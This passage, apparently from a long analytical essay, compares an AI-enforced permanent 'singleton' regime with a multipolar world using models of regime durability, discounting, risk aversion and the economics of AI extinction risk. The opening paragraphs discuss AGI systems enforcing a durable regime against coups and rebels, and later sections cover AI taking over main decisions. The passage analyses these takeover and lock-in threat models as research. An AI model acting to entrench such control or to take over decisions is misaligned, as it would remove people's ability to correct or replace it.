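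The paper then reviews why past regimes fell. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. AGI systems would not grow old or betray their ruler, and they could outnumber any rebels. Death may have mattered less than people assume, since one analysis the paper cites found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. A durable regime would therefore have to prevent coups and revolts as well as solve succession.

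The authors consider the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain that AI systems could be aligned and kept from drifting. They are especially confident that stability is possible for millions of years on Earth, because a regime that accepted complete stagnation could last that long. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens interfere.

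Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software never dies, but it "rots" over time. He also doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning leaves untouched, or that one system would improve fast enough to take over the world. He adds that any power that ruled Earth would probably meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

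The alien deadline is a thousand times longer than the baseline future, so it makes no difference here. Hanson's examples are good evidence that institutions drift if nobody stops them. They are weaker evidence about a regime that tries to prevent drift, since no firm or nation has been able to restore its founders from a backup and have them inspect their successors. But no one has run an AI institution for even a century, and a safeguard could fail in a way its designers never tested.

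A regime also doesn't need all these methods at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Suppose the chance of reaching each new stage is 90%, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. Fewer than one regime in five would last the full million years, but the average duration would still be about 220,000 years because the few survivors last so long. A history of failed regimes therefore doesn't rule out a high average duration.

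In the baseline, a flawed lock-in that lasts 1,000 centuries on average and then gives way to a full recovery costs

0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000/10,000 = 2.5%,

not 25%. The singleton then does better than a multipolar world that loses 9.1%. The break-even duration is about 3,600 centuries.

This favours the singleton, because it assumes that flawed regimes fall, good ones last forever, and the world does perfectly after a fall. If every singleton, good or bad, instead falls after 1,000 centuries and leaves an ordinary multipolar world behind, the expected loss is 10.7%, and the multipolar world is again slightly ahead.

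A short-lived singleton is also poor protection against terminal catastrophes. With h at 0.001, a world that is multipolar throughout has an expected value of about 1,000 units. Adding 1,000 centuries of the baseline singleton at the start raises that to about 1,750 units. The world still loses more than 82% of the reference future's value, because the hazard returns when the singleton falls.

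## How discounting the future changes the ranking

The calculations so far leave out discounting, which gives a harm or benefit less weight the later it comes. At a rate of 1% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 37% as much as the same benefit today, and a benefit a thousand years away counts for about 1/22,000 as much. In a multipolar world with occasional terminal catastrophes, most of the loss comes much more than a thousand years from now, so even a low discount rate can decide which future scores worse.

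### Reasons for discounting

Economists discount for several reasons, and most of them do not apply here. One is that later generations will probably be richer. An extra $100 does less good for a rich person than for a poor one, so money that arrives later tends to be worth less. The Ramsey rule, which goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, adds this wealth effect to plain impatience:

discount rate = δ + ηG.

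Here δ is the yearly rate of pure time preference, G is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. (Economists usually write g for growth, but g already stands for the chance of a wrong goal.) If η is 1, someone twice as rich benefits half as much from an extra dollar, and growth of 1.6% with δ at 0.5% gives a discount rate of 2.1%. A fuller version of the rule subtracts a term for uncertain growth, because a cautious planner saves more in case the future turns out poor.

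The discount rate has a large effect on climate policy. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) contrast the economist Nicholas Stern's central rate of 1.4% with William Nordhaus's long-term rate of 4.5%. A million dollars of damage a century from now counts as about $250,000 today at Stern's rate and about $12,000 at Nordhaus's.

The wealth effect doesn't apply when we discount value itself. Ord points out that it concerns how much good money does, and a unit of value already measures the good. A happy year isn't worth less because the person living it is rich. Happiness also can't be invested to earn interest, so investment returns give no reason to discount it.

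People also discount because humanity may not be around to enjoy a later benefit. The model already covers this risk with the terminal hazard h, so a further discount for it would count it twice. Using the same rate for both futures would also assume that they are equally dangerous, which is in dispute. Ord prefers to compare the possible outcomes directly, since the danger may vary over time and our choices may affect it.

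That leaves pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less only because it comes later.

### The discounted model

Let p be the rate of pure time preference per century, so that a unit of value t centuries away counts as e^(−pt). The whole reference future then has a discounted value of 1/p centuries' worth, and 1/p serves as an effective horizon. (This treats the future as endless, but at the rates used below the centuries after the ten-thousandth add almost nothing.) At a rate of 1% a year, p equals 1, so the reference future counts as one century's worth of value, with 63% of the weight in the next century and 95% in the next three.

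Let V be the discounted value of a multipolar world that is in a good period. We can treat V like the price of an asset, whose return at rate p must equal what it produces minus what it can expect to lose:

pV = 1 − hV − (r − h)(1 − e^(−pd))V.

The world produces one unit per century. Terminal catastrophes, at rate h, destroy all of V. Setbacks, at rate r − h, postpone it by d centuries, which shrinks it to e^(−pd)V. Solving for V and dividing by 1/p gives the share of the reference future's value that the multipolar world keeps:

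p / (p + h + (r − h)(1 − e^(−pd))).

If one catastrophe in 100 is terminal, h is 0.001. With r at 0.1, d at 1 and p at 1, the multipolar world keeps a share of 1/(1 + 0.001 + 0.063), or about 94%. Its loss falls from about 90% without discounting to 6%. The singleton still loses 25%, because a goal that is wrong from the start destroys the same share of every century's value, however much weight each century gets. Discounting therefore reverses the ranking and makes the multipolar world much better than the singleton.

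The formula adds h and p, so pure time preference has the same effect as an extra terminal hazard shared by both futures. At 1% a year, it is a thousand times as large as the actual hazard.

| Pure time preference per year | Effective horizon | Multipolar world's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 10,000 centuries | 90% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 centuries | 52% |
| 0.0043% (break-even) | About 230 centuries | 25% |
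| 0.1% | 10 centuries | 9.4% |
| 1% | 1 century | 6.0% |
| 3% | 33 years | 3.1% |

The break-even discount rate is 0.0043% a year, at which a benefit loses half its weight after 16,000 years. Someone who prefers the singleton because of rare terminal catastrophes therefore needs a discount rate of zero or very close to it. The difference between 0 and 0.1% matters far more to the ranking than the difference between 0.1% and 3%.

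### A flaw that takes two centuries to show

Discounting can also reverse the ranking in the singleton's favour. Suppose no catastrophe is terminal, and a wrong goal does no harm for two centuries and then destroys half of all value. A slightly wrong goal might well behave like this if it causes trouble only in an advanced civilisation, as a mistaken theory of wellbeing does.

Without discounting, two good centuries out of 10,000 make no visible difference, and the singleton loses 25% against the multipolar world's 9.1%. At 1% a year, the singleton's loss is

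0.25 × e^(−2) ≈ 3.4%,

while the multipolar world loses 5.9%. The singleton now scores better. The break-even rate in this case is about 0.65% a year.

Discounting favours whichever future loses its value later. In the multipolar world, the chance of being in recovery rises from zero to about its long-run level within the first century, so the expected loss from setbacks starts early. The expected loss from terminal catastrophes builds up over hundreds of centuries. The loss from the singleton's delayed flaw falls between these two in timing.

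If the multipolar world has terminal catastrophes and the singleton has a delayed flaw, the ranking changes twice as the discount rate rises. Below about 0.004% a year, the singleton scores better because the terminal losses still count. Between that rate and about 0.64%, the multipolar world scores better. Above 0.64%, the singleton is ahead again because its flaw is too distant to matter much.

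These results assume that a good century is worth the same whenever it occurs. If value grew by 1% a year, the growth would exactly cancel a 1% discount, but no civilisation could sustain that growth forever. One that spread through space in every direction at a constant speed would grow only as the cube of time, and a constant discount rate would eventually outweigh that growth. Cubic growth would still undo the second reversal, though. If value in both futures grows as the cube of time, then at a 1% annual discount rate the delayed flaw reduces the singleton's value by about 21%. The multipolar world loses about 9%, so it scores higher.

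### The dispute over pure time preference

Most moral philosophers think the rate should be zero, and so did the economists Arthur Pigou, Frank Ramsey and Roy Harrod. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 148 deaths five centuries from now. If all those people matter equally, their dates of birth don't seem to justify the difference.

Ord also doubts that people really have such a preference. Someone who takes one treat now over two later may just be giving in to temptation against their better judgement. Even if people are impatient about their own lives, experiments suggest they are roughly indifferent to when a benefit reaches somebody else, such as a child or a member of a future generation. Choices about the future of civilisation mostly affect other people.

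Some economists reply that a public body should follow people's actual preferences rather than those a philosopher recommends. Nordhaus takes his discount rate from observed returns on capital, but these mostly reveal how people trade off their own consumption at different dates. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that nobody can ask the unborn how they would weigh one generation against another, and that economists do not usually ask the living either. Graham (2017) did ask in a British survey of nearly 10,000 adults, reported in *Do people favour policies that protect future generations?* The results cast doubt on the common assumption that the public cares much more about its own welfare than about that of later generations.

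Impatience may also have an evolutionary explanation. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) suggests that in an unpredictable environment, animals that took what they could get straight away had an advantage. If that is right, much of our impatience is a rough allowance for danger, which the model already counts separately.

Another objection to a zero discount rate, made by the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that it would require the present generation to save an enormous part of its income for descendants who will probably be richer anyway. This is a good reason to limit how much anyone has to sacrifice. But it gives no reason to think a later loss is smaller, which is what matters when comparing the losses in the two futures.

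*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) quotes an anonymous philosopher who defends partiality, writing that we may give greater weight to "those nearer and dearer to us". Most people care more about their grandchildren than about strangers in the distant future. But this emotional distance levels off. People living 5,000 years from now are hardly more remote from us than those living 4,000 years from now, yet a discount rate of 1% a year gives the earlier group 22,000 times the weight. Partiality might support a steep discount over the next few generations, followed by almost none.

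Tjalling Koopmans pointed out that if the future never ends and each year counts equally, total value can be infinite, and two infinite totals are hard to compare. Ord avoids this problem by considering only futures that end, however late, as the baseline does with its 10,000 centuries. He adds that discounting would not always solve it, because value that grew faster than the discount rate would still add up to infinity.

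For comparing whole futures, the argument for a zero discount rate seems stronger. The economists' best replies concern what people owe to others or how they actually behave, and neither makes a distant loss smaller. But decades of debate have not settled the question, as a 2025 article in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation notes. The article also criticizes the way researchers often present an ethical choice of rate as a scientific finding.

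### What the experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. They contacted 627 in 2014 and used 197 responses, 180 of which gave a rate of pure time preference. The most common rate was zero, and 38% of the rates were between 0 and 0.1%. The median was 0.5% a year, the mean 1.1% and the highest 8%. These answers do not support the broad consensus for a rate at or near zero that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported.

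Nesje and colleagues later put the same questions to philosophers. They found only 46 with relevant publications, of whom 29 replied and 14 gave a rate. The median rate was 0.075%. Several philosophers objected to reducing the matter to a single number. The median is imprecise because so few gave a rate, though the difference from the economists was statistically significant.

Philosophers and economists nevertheless recommended similar overall discount rates, with medians of 2.4% and 2%. The philosophers' median η was higher (1.25 versus 1), which offset their lower pure time preference. Their agreement on the overall rate doesn't help here, because η doesn't affect the rate at which we discount value.

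Neither survey included questions about singletons, so applying the answers to the two futures is an inference. The table shows the inferred results for both cases above.

| Pure time preference per year | Multipolar loss, 1 in 100 catastrophes terminal | Multipolar loss, none terminal | Singleton's loss, flaw delayed two centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075% (philosophers' median) | 9.8% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
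| 0.5% (economists' median) | 7.4% | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| 1.1% (economists' mean) | 5.7% | 5.7% | 2.8% |

At all three rates, the multipolar world with terminal catastrophes scores higher than a singleton that is flawed from the start and loses 25%. Even the philosophers' median is more than 17 times the break-even rate. If the flaw is delayed, the multipolar world scores higher at both groups' medians, but the singleton scores higher at the economists' mean.

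Some respondents may have given rates that reflect more than pure time preference. One economist, for example, suggested about 0.2% to reflect catastrophic risk. If a small positive rate was given for that reason, the discount rate here should be zero and the risk should be counted in h, which would restore the singleton's lead in the first case. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) explains that when the right rate is uncertain, the average over the possible rates falls towards the lowest of them in the long run.

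### Counting only people now alive

A person-affecting view that counts only people now alive also shortens the period that matters. Unlike discounting, it gives no weight to a child born next century but full weight to anyone alive today who is still living then. The length of that period depends on how long people live.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this view to ask when humanity should launch a superintelligent AI. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy if

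(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting could make the launch safer, but people would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s + ρ),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and ρ is pure time preference. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The formula then recommends waiting about eight months without discounting and about 2.6 years with ρ at 3%. Starting from a 50% risk, the waits are about 9.4 and 11.3 years.

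Discounting delays the launch here because most of the gain is extra centuries of life, which come late. If life after the launch were also much better, discounting could instead bring it forward, since an impatient person would not want to put off the improvement.

Across his models, Bostrom finds that long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at an intermediate pace. He favours moving quickly until the technology exists, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years while researchers study the actual system. He says this does not by itself support any particular policy, and warns that enforcing a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction.

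Bostrom notes in a footnote that people often discount the immediate future far more steeply than the distant future, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A decision-maker who discounts this way might repeatedly postpone a launch. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this among several actors, but he worries more about a single dominant actor, or singleton. By the same reasoning, a singleton might keep putting off correcting a flaw it knew about, though this is an inference from his argument.

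In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for its narrow focus. Many living people care about future generations, and a calculation based on their own years of wellbeing leaves that out. Häggström expects that most people would be appalled by an offer of a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy way out, because Bostrom can always answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

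The last charge seems too harsh. Bostrom states the restriction in the title and the abstract, and a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The objection about preferences is stronger. Respecting existing people's wishes differs from maximising their life expectancy, and the British survey suggests that many of them care about future generations, though Häggström's prediction about what people would accept is also a guess.

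Bostrom does not compare singletons with multipolar worlds, so applying his work to that comparison is also an inference. For people with 40 years left, ordinary mortality works like a discount rate of 2.5% a year. The multipolar world then loses less than 4%, even if every catastrophe kills everyone alive, because most of them will die of other causes first. A singleton that is flawed from the start still loses 25%.

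With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, mortality acts like an annual discount rate of only 0.07%, close to the philosophers' median. People who live that long have much more to fear from catastrophes, because even a catastrophe that civilisation recovers from is a permanent loss for anyone it kills. If every catastrophe killed everyone alive, the multipolar world would lose 58% of the value that matters on this view, even if later generations rebuilt everything. The multipolar world would do worse than the singleton if each catastrophe killed more than about 18% of people.

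## How attitudes to risk change the ranking

A 1% chance of losing everything has the same expected loss as losing 1% for certain, but many people think the gamble is worse. Their view counts more heavily against a singleton, which is one large gamble, than against a multipolar world, whose setbacks largely average out.

### Four rules for choosing under risk

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher named Sheila choosing between two nature reserves. At one she is certain to see 49 new species. At the other she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks these are equally likely. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, however many she has already seen. The table shows how four decision rules score her options.

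| Rule | Formula | 49 birds for certain | 50% chance of 100 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ pᵢvᵢ | 49 | 50 |
| Diminishing utility, with u(v) = √v | Σ pᵢu(vᵢ) | 7 | 5 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, with R(P) = P² | v₁ + Σ (vⱼ − vⱼ₋₁)R(Pⱼ) | 49 | 25 |
| Maximin | lowest vᵢ | 49 | 0 |

Expected-value maximisation multiplies the value v of each outcome by its probability p and adds up the results. It narrowly favours the gamble.

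Economists usually model risk aversion by converting value into utility with a function u that rises more and more slowly. If u is the square root, 100 birds have only twice the utility of 25, so the certain option ranks higher. But this implies that each additional bird matters less to Sheila than the one before, and we have assumed that it doesn't.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, changes the weights instead. It starts with the worst outcome, v₁, and adds each possible improvement in turn. An expected-value maximiser would multiply each improvement by Pⱼ, the probability of doing at least that well, but Buchak's rule multiplies it by R(Pⱼ), where the function R represents the person's attitude to risk. If R squares the probability, the gamble is valued as if it were run twice and only the worse result kept. Sheila then has a 25% chance of seeing 100 birds,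 because both runs must be lucky.

Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcome, so it ranks one bird for certain above a 99.9% chance of 100 birds. Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* treats maximin as the extreme case of Buchak's rule, which gives no weight to anything above the worst outcome in that case.

Buchak's rule can explain some common choices that diminishing utility cannot. In the best-known case, described by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. With ordinary utilities, both choices depend only on whether an 11% chance of $1 million is better than a 10% chance of $5 million, so no utility function fits both. Buchak's rule fits both if, for example,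 $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million and the rule squares the chance of getting at least each amount. The first gamble then scores 0.99, against 1 for the certain million. In the second pair, the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02, against 0.012 for the 11% chance of $1 million.

Raising the probability to a power k gives a scale of caution, with k = 1 for someone who is neutral about risk. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's rough limit for a reasonable person, who would care about the worse half of outcomes at most five times as much as the better half. At that limit, k is about 2.6, and the person would swap the 50% chance of 100 birds for 17 birds.

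### When caution favours the multipolar world

Suppose the singleton has a 25% chance of a wrong goal, and a wrong goal destroys 30% of the future's value (g = 0.25, f = 0.3). Its expected loss is 7.5%, so it scores better than the baseline multipolar world, which loses 9.1%. With squared probabilities, the share of value that the singleton keeps is

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75² ≈ 0.869,

which is a loss of 13.1%. Squaring has, in effect, raised the chance of a wrong goal from 25% to 44%.

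The multipolar loss hardly changes, because its total has a standard deviation of only about 27 units. Taking the worse of two such histories raises the average loss from 909 units to about 925 (9.2%), and the multipolar world now ranks ahead.

The next table shows the certain loss that each rule treats as equivalent to each future.

| Rule | Singleton | Multipolar world |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 7.5% | 9.1% |
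| Diminishing utility, using the logarithm of the share kept | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Risk-weighted, with squared probabilities | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Maximin | 30% | Nearly 100% |

The logarithm doesn't curve enough over this range to change the ranking. A more sharply curved function, such as −1/v, changes it by raising the singleton's figure to 9.7%. Such functions have the same shape as the bounded theories of value discussed earlier, but here the curve represents caution about risk.

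Maximin reverses the ranking again because the multipolar world could, in principle, suffer a new catastrophe as soon as it recovered from the last one. The chance that this world loses even 30% of its value is less than one in 10⁸⁰⁰, but maximin ignores probabilities. This makes it a poor guide here, because a tiny change in which outcomes are possible in the model can determine the ranking.

### When caution favours the singleton

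In the earlier case where one catastrophe in 100 is terminal (h = 0.001), the multipolar world keeps 10% of the reference future's value on average. It therefore has a higher expected value than a bad singleton that is certain to keep 8% (g = 1, f = 0.92).

The chance that this world is still going after t good centuries is e^(−ht). Squaring that chance gives e^(−2ht), which is the survival curve of a world with twice the hazard. The average therefore falls from 1,000 good centuries to 500, and the share of value falls from 10% to 5%. The singleton's 8% is certain, so it doesn't change, and the singleton is now the better choice.

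More generally, a power of k multiplies the terminal hazard by k. The table shows both cases at several levels of caution.

| k | Birds for certain worth a 50% chance of 100 | Loss, singleton with g = 0.25 and f = 0.3 | Loss, multipolar world that always recovers | Share kept, multipolar world with h = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.5% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 1.25 | 42 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8% |
| 2 | 25 | 13.1% | 9.2% | 5% |
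| 2.6 | 17 | 15.7% | 9.3% | 3.9% |

By coincidence, both reversals happen at a k of about 1.25. That is mild caution, and a person with this attitude would still choose the gamble over 40 birds.

Risk aversion penalises whichever future is the larger gamble, whether it is a singleton or a multipolar world. If both are large gambles, it may barely affect the ranking. With the original baseline singleton, the break-even point was about one terminal catastrophe in 2,300. Squaring raises that singleton's loss from 25% to 37.5%, but it also doubles the terminal hazard, so the break-even point hardly changes.

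### When extinction is not the worst outcome

The outcomes compared so far have included nothing worse than losing everything. If some futures are worse than an empty world, extinction moves from the bottom of the ranking to somewhere in the middle, and a cautious person may then see it as the safe option.

Suppose a singleton has a 65% chance of the right goal, and that a wrong goal produces a world as bad as the reference future is good. It keeps 30% of the reference future's value on average, three times as much as the multipolar world with a terminal hazard of 0.001. With squared probabilities its score is

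−1 + 2 × 0.65² = −0.155.

That is worse than extinction and well below the multipolar world's 5%. The multipolar world scores higher only because it is assumed never to become worse than nothing. Under that assumption, a terminal catastrophe can cut a good history short but not lead to a million years of misery.

With squared probabilities, a future that will be either as good as possible or equally bad is worth having only if the good outcome is more than 71% likely, compared with 50% under expected value.

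### Pettigrew's challenge to longtermism

Pettigrew uses this feature of risk aversion to challenge longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and make it good. Longtermists usually argue from expected value that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth a great deal.

Pettigrew's model has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life.

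| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support a charity that makes extinction less likely or one that works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Either donation changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. In expected value, the first donation adds about a billion years of extremely happy life, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

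A k of 1.5 reverses the result. The best outcome's weight is its probability raised to the power of 1.5, which is about 3 in 100 million. The worst outcome's weight is one minus the weighted chance of avoiding it, or about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so making a long future more likely does more harm than good. At this level of caution, Sheila would accept about 35 birds instead of the gamble, which does not seem extreme.

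The conclusion depends on some of the numbers, though not on the initial probability of extinction. At k = 1.5, it fails if art, science and other achievements make the happy future worth more than 2.5 times as much. At k = 1.6, it holds even if they make that future worth eight times as much. If both charities also spend money on improving whatever future there is, then at k = 1.5 the one that prevents extinction ranks higher once that spending slightly improves the odds of a happy future over a miserable one. At k = 1.7, it ranks higher only if the spending improves those odds nearly tenfold.

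This argument would advise only cautious people, but Pettigrew extends it to everyone. In one example, the leader of a group of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Three of the eight would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that when a choice could harm other people, their attitudes to risk should guide it, with extra weight for the more cautious. Most people seem to be risk-averse, and people in the future probably will be too. So perhaps even a donor who is comfortable with risk should support the charity that hastens extinction.

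Pettigrew doesn't recommend this. Many readers will take the conclusion as proof that a premise is false, but Pettigrew stays neutral on whether to give up the moral theory or accept the result.

### Why the challenge may not support extinction

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that there are better ways to prevent a miserable future, and suggest working directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. If two projects reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes a happy or mediocre future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk.

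They also doubt that anyone could bring about a painless end. A voluntary movement would need everyone to take part. The more realistic methods, such as war or reckless AI development, could leave survivors in the kind of world the cautious donor fears.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer another explanation for the case of the climbers, that people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. This principle also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has consented, even if the doctor does not know the patient's general attitude to risk.

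Appealing to other people's attitudes to risk is especially awkward when our choices determine who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a prospective parent who can have a child now, with equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, or have a different child later who is certain to have a satisfactory one. The first child would grow up cautious, which favours waiting, and the second would grow up adventurous, which favours the gamble. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude therefore implies that the parent chose wrongly.

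Mogensen raises a related objection, that respecting people's attitudes to risk should mean asking how each person would rate their own prospects and then combining the answers. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and applies a shared risk function to the totals. The two methods can disagree. In one of Mogensen's examples, based on the Allais choices, two people prefer the same option for themselves, although the alternative is certain to produce the same total welfare. Someone who cares only about good outcomes has no reason to follow their preference, so the principle of respecting it must come from some other part of morality.

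But we can't ask how a person would rate a gamble if that person exists in only some of its outcomes. Mogensen considers a repair that first rates each possible population's prospects and then applies risk weighting across the populations. Under this repair, adding a person with a life worth living can lower an option's score even when nothing else changes, which is hard to accept. In an example with three equally likely outcomes, the score falls from 6.67 to 4.56.

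These objections are much stronger against the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people. They do not show that a person who is already cautious is wrong to give the miserable future extra weight. The reply that there are better ways to prevent misery works against both claims. It also applies to the comparison of futures, because people who fear a cruel singleton can try to make one less likely without hoping for a terminal catastrophe.

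Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add an example that raises doubts about the decision rule. Two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, each worth 100, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, each worth −100. With squared probabilities, either planet's future scores −2, so a cautious planner would rather have it empty. If humanity waits before ending itself, it has a 50% chance of also being able to prevent civilisation on the other planet. Yet waiting scores −15.5, while immediate extinction scores −2. The chance to remove a second unacceptable gamble lowers the plan's score because the new middling outcome takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

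### Fear of bad outcomes and fear of wasted effort

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes two kinds of risk aversion: wanting to avoid the worst states of the world and wanting to be sure of making a difference. It also covers ambiguity aversion, which is extra caution when the probabilities are uncertain.

In the report's model, a risky long-term project to reduce existential risk is worth about 100,000 units per $1,000 to a risk-neutral donor. For a donor moderately averse to the worst states of the world, the value falls to about 20,000, which is still higher than that of a campaign for better conditions for hens. But for a donor moderately averse to making no difference or making things worse, it falls to about −200,000, while the value of the hen campaign stays positive.

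These figures depend on many uncertain inputs, but they show that the term "risk-averse" is not specific enough. Ranking two whole futures means comparing states of the world. Someone deciding whether to spend years trying to bring about one of them might also worry that the effort will fail or backfire, and could reasonably decline even after concluding that that future is better.

### Whether caution survives many choices

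Caution hardly changes the multipolar world's loss because its setbacks average out. Stefánsson explains the same effect with a bet that is equally likely to lose one unit of wellbeing or gain two. A cautious planner who squares probabilities scores a single bet at −0.25 and refuses it. A bundle of 100 independent bets has an expected gain of 50 and only a 0.04% chance of an overall loss. The same planner scores the bundle at about 41.5 and should accept it.

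The bets must be independent. In the baseline, everyone knows that catastrophes arrive at a rate of 0.1 per century, and only their timing is random. If the rate is instead fixed but unknown, and equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.2, the multipolar world's average loss is still about 9.3%, but squaring raises it to about 13%, level with the singleton in the first reversal. Uncertainty about the rate does not average out, even over a million years, because the same rate applies in every century.

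Stefánsson also argues that a cautious society should be more willing to try uncertain reforms if it takes a long view, provided it can stop the harmful ones. A failed reform then harms about one generation, while a successful one keeps benefiting later generations. Lock-in removes the ability to stop harmful reforms. A terminal catastrophe also undermines the argument, because it ends the series of gambles before good and bad outcomes can average out.

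Some philosophers argue that repetition makes risk aversion almost irrelevant in practice. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* illustrates the argument with a $50 donation that can either cure one person of blindness for certain or give a 1% chance of curing 101. Expected value slightly favours the gamble. Under a risk-averse rule that squares probabilities, a single gamble is worth only about 0.01 cures. But people make many such choices over their lives, and perhaps they should choose the best overall plan and stick to it. Over enough repetitions, the average result of the gambles comes very close to its expected value, so even a cautious person should choose them.

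The number of repetitions needed depends on the margin. In this example, the switch comes after roughly 320,000 repetitions, or $16 million in donations. If the gamble could cure 200 people instead of 101, a little over 100 repetitions would be enough. Wilkinson puts the switch in this example at 11, which appears to be a mistake. Eleven gambles have only about a 10% chance of curing anyone, and with squared probabilities they are worth about 1.1 cures, while choosing the certain option 11 times cures 11 people.

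Wilkinson accepts that cautious and risk-neutral rules agree in many long sequences, but shows that there are important exceptions. They can still disagree when:

- the options have equal expected value;
- the stakes are unusually high;
- the person has certain attitudes to risk;
- few decisions remain.

The argument also relies on the disputed idea that we should judge each choice as part of a lifelong plan. The choice between a permanent singleton and a multipolar world is a clear exception, because the stakes are enormous and we can't make it again.

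*Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives a different argument against caution. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it would be evidence for, as well as by what it causes. Wilkinson argues that, on plausible assumptions about the world, anyone who accepts this theory should be risk-neutral in moral decisions. If so, the reversals above disappear for people who accept the theory, though many decision theorists reject it.

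### How much extinction risk an economic planner would accept

Economists have studied a closely related gamble, in which AI makes everyone much richer but might kill them. They mostly express caution through diminishing utility, using the function

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ).

Here C is consumption, and a higher θ means extra consumption loses its value faster. When θ is 1, the function becomes a logarithm. If θ is 1 or less, utility can grow without limit, but if θ is greater than 1, utility never exceeds 1/(θ − 1).

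Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. With θ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption about 55-fold and carries a 33% total chance of extinction. With θ at 2, society should stop after four or five years, when the total risk has reached 4%. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, richer people have more reason to protect their survival.

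*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over the main decisions. A planner compares this with a world in which humans stay in charge, growth continues at 1.75% a year, and AI poses no threat to survival. In one version, the AI either kills everyone immediately or brings permanent prosperity. In another, extinction is certain but comes later. The table shows the planner's limits if the AI raises growth to 30% and the discount rate is 3% a year.

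| θ | Is utility bounded? | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | Anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | No | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | Yes | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner consider values of θ above 1 realistic, so they conclude that the planner would refuse almost any risk. Even at a θ of 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They argue that society spends far too little on AI safety.

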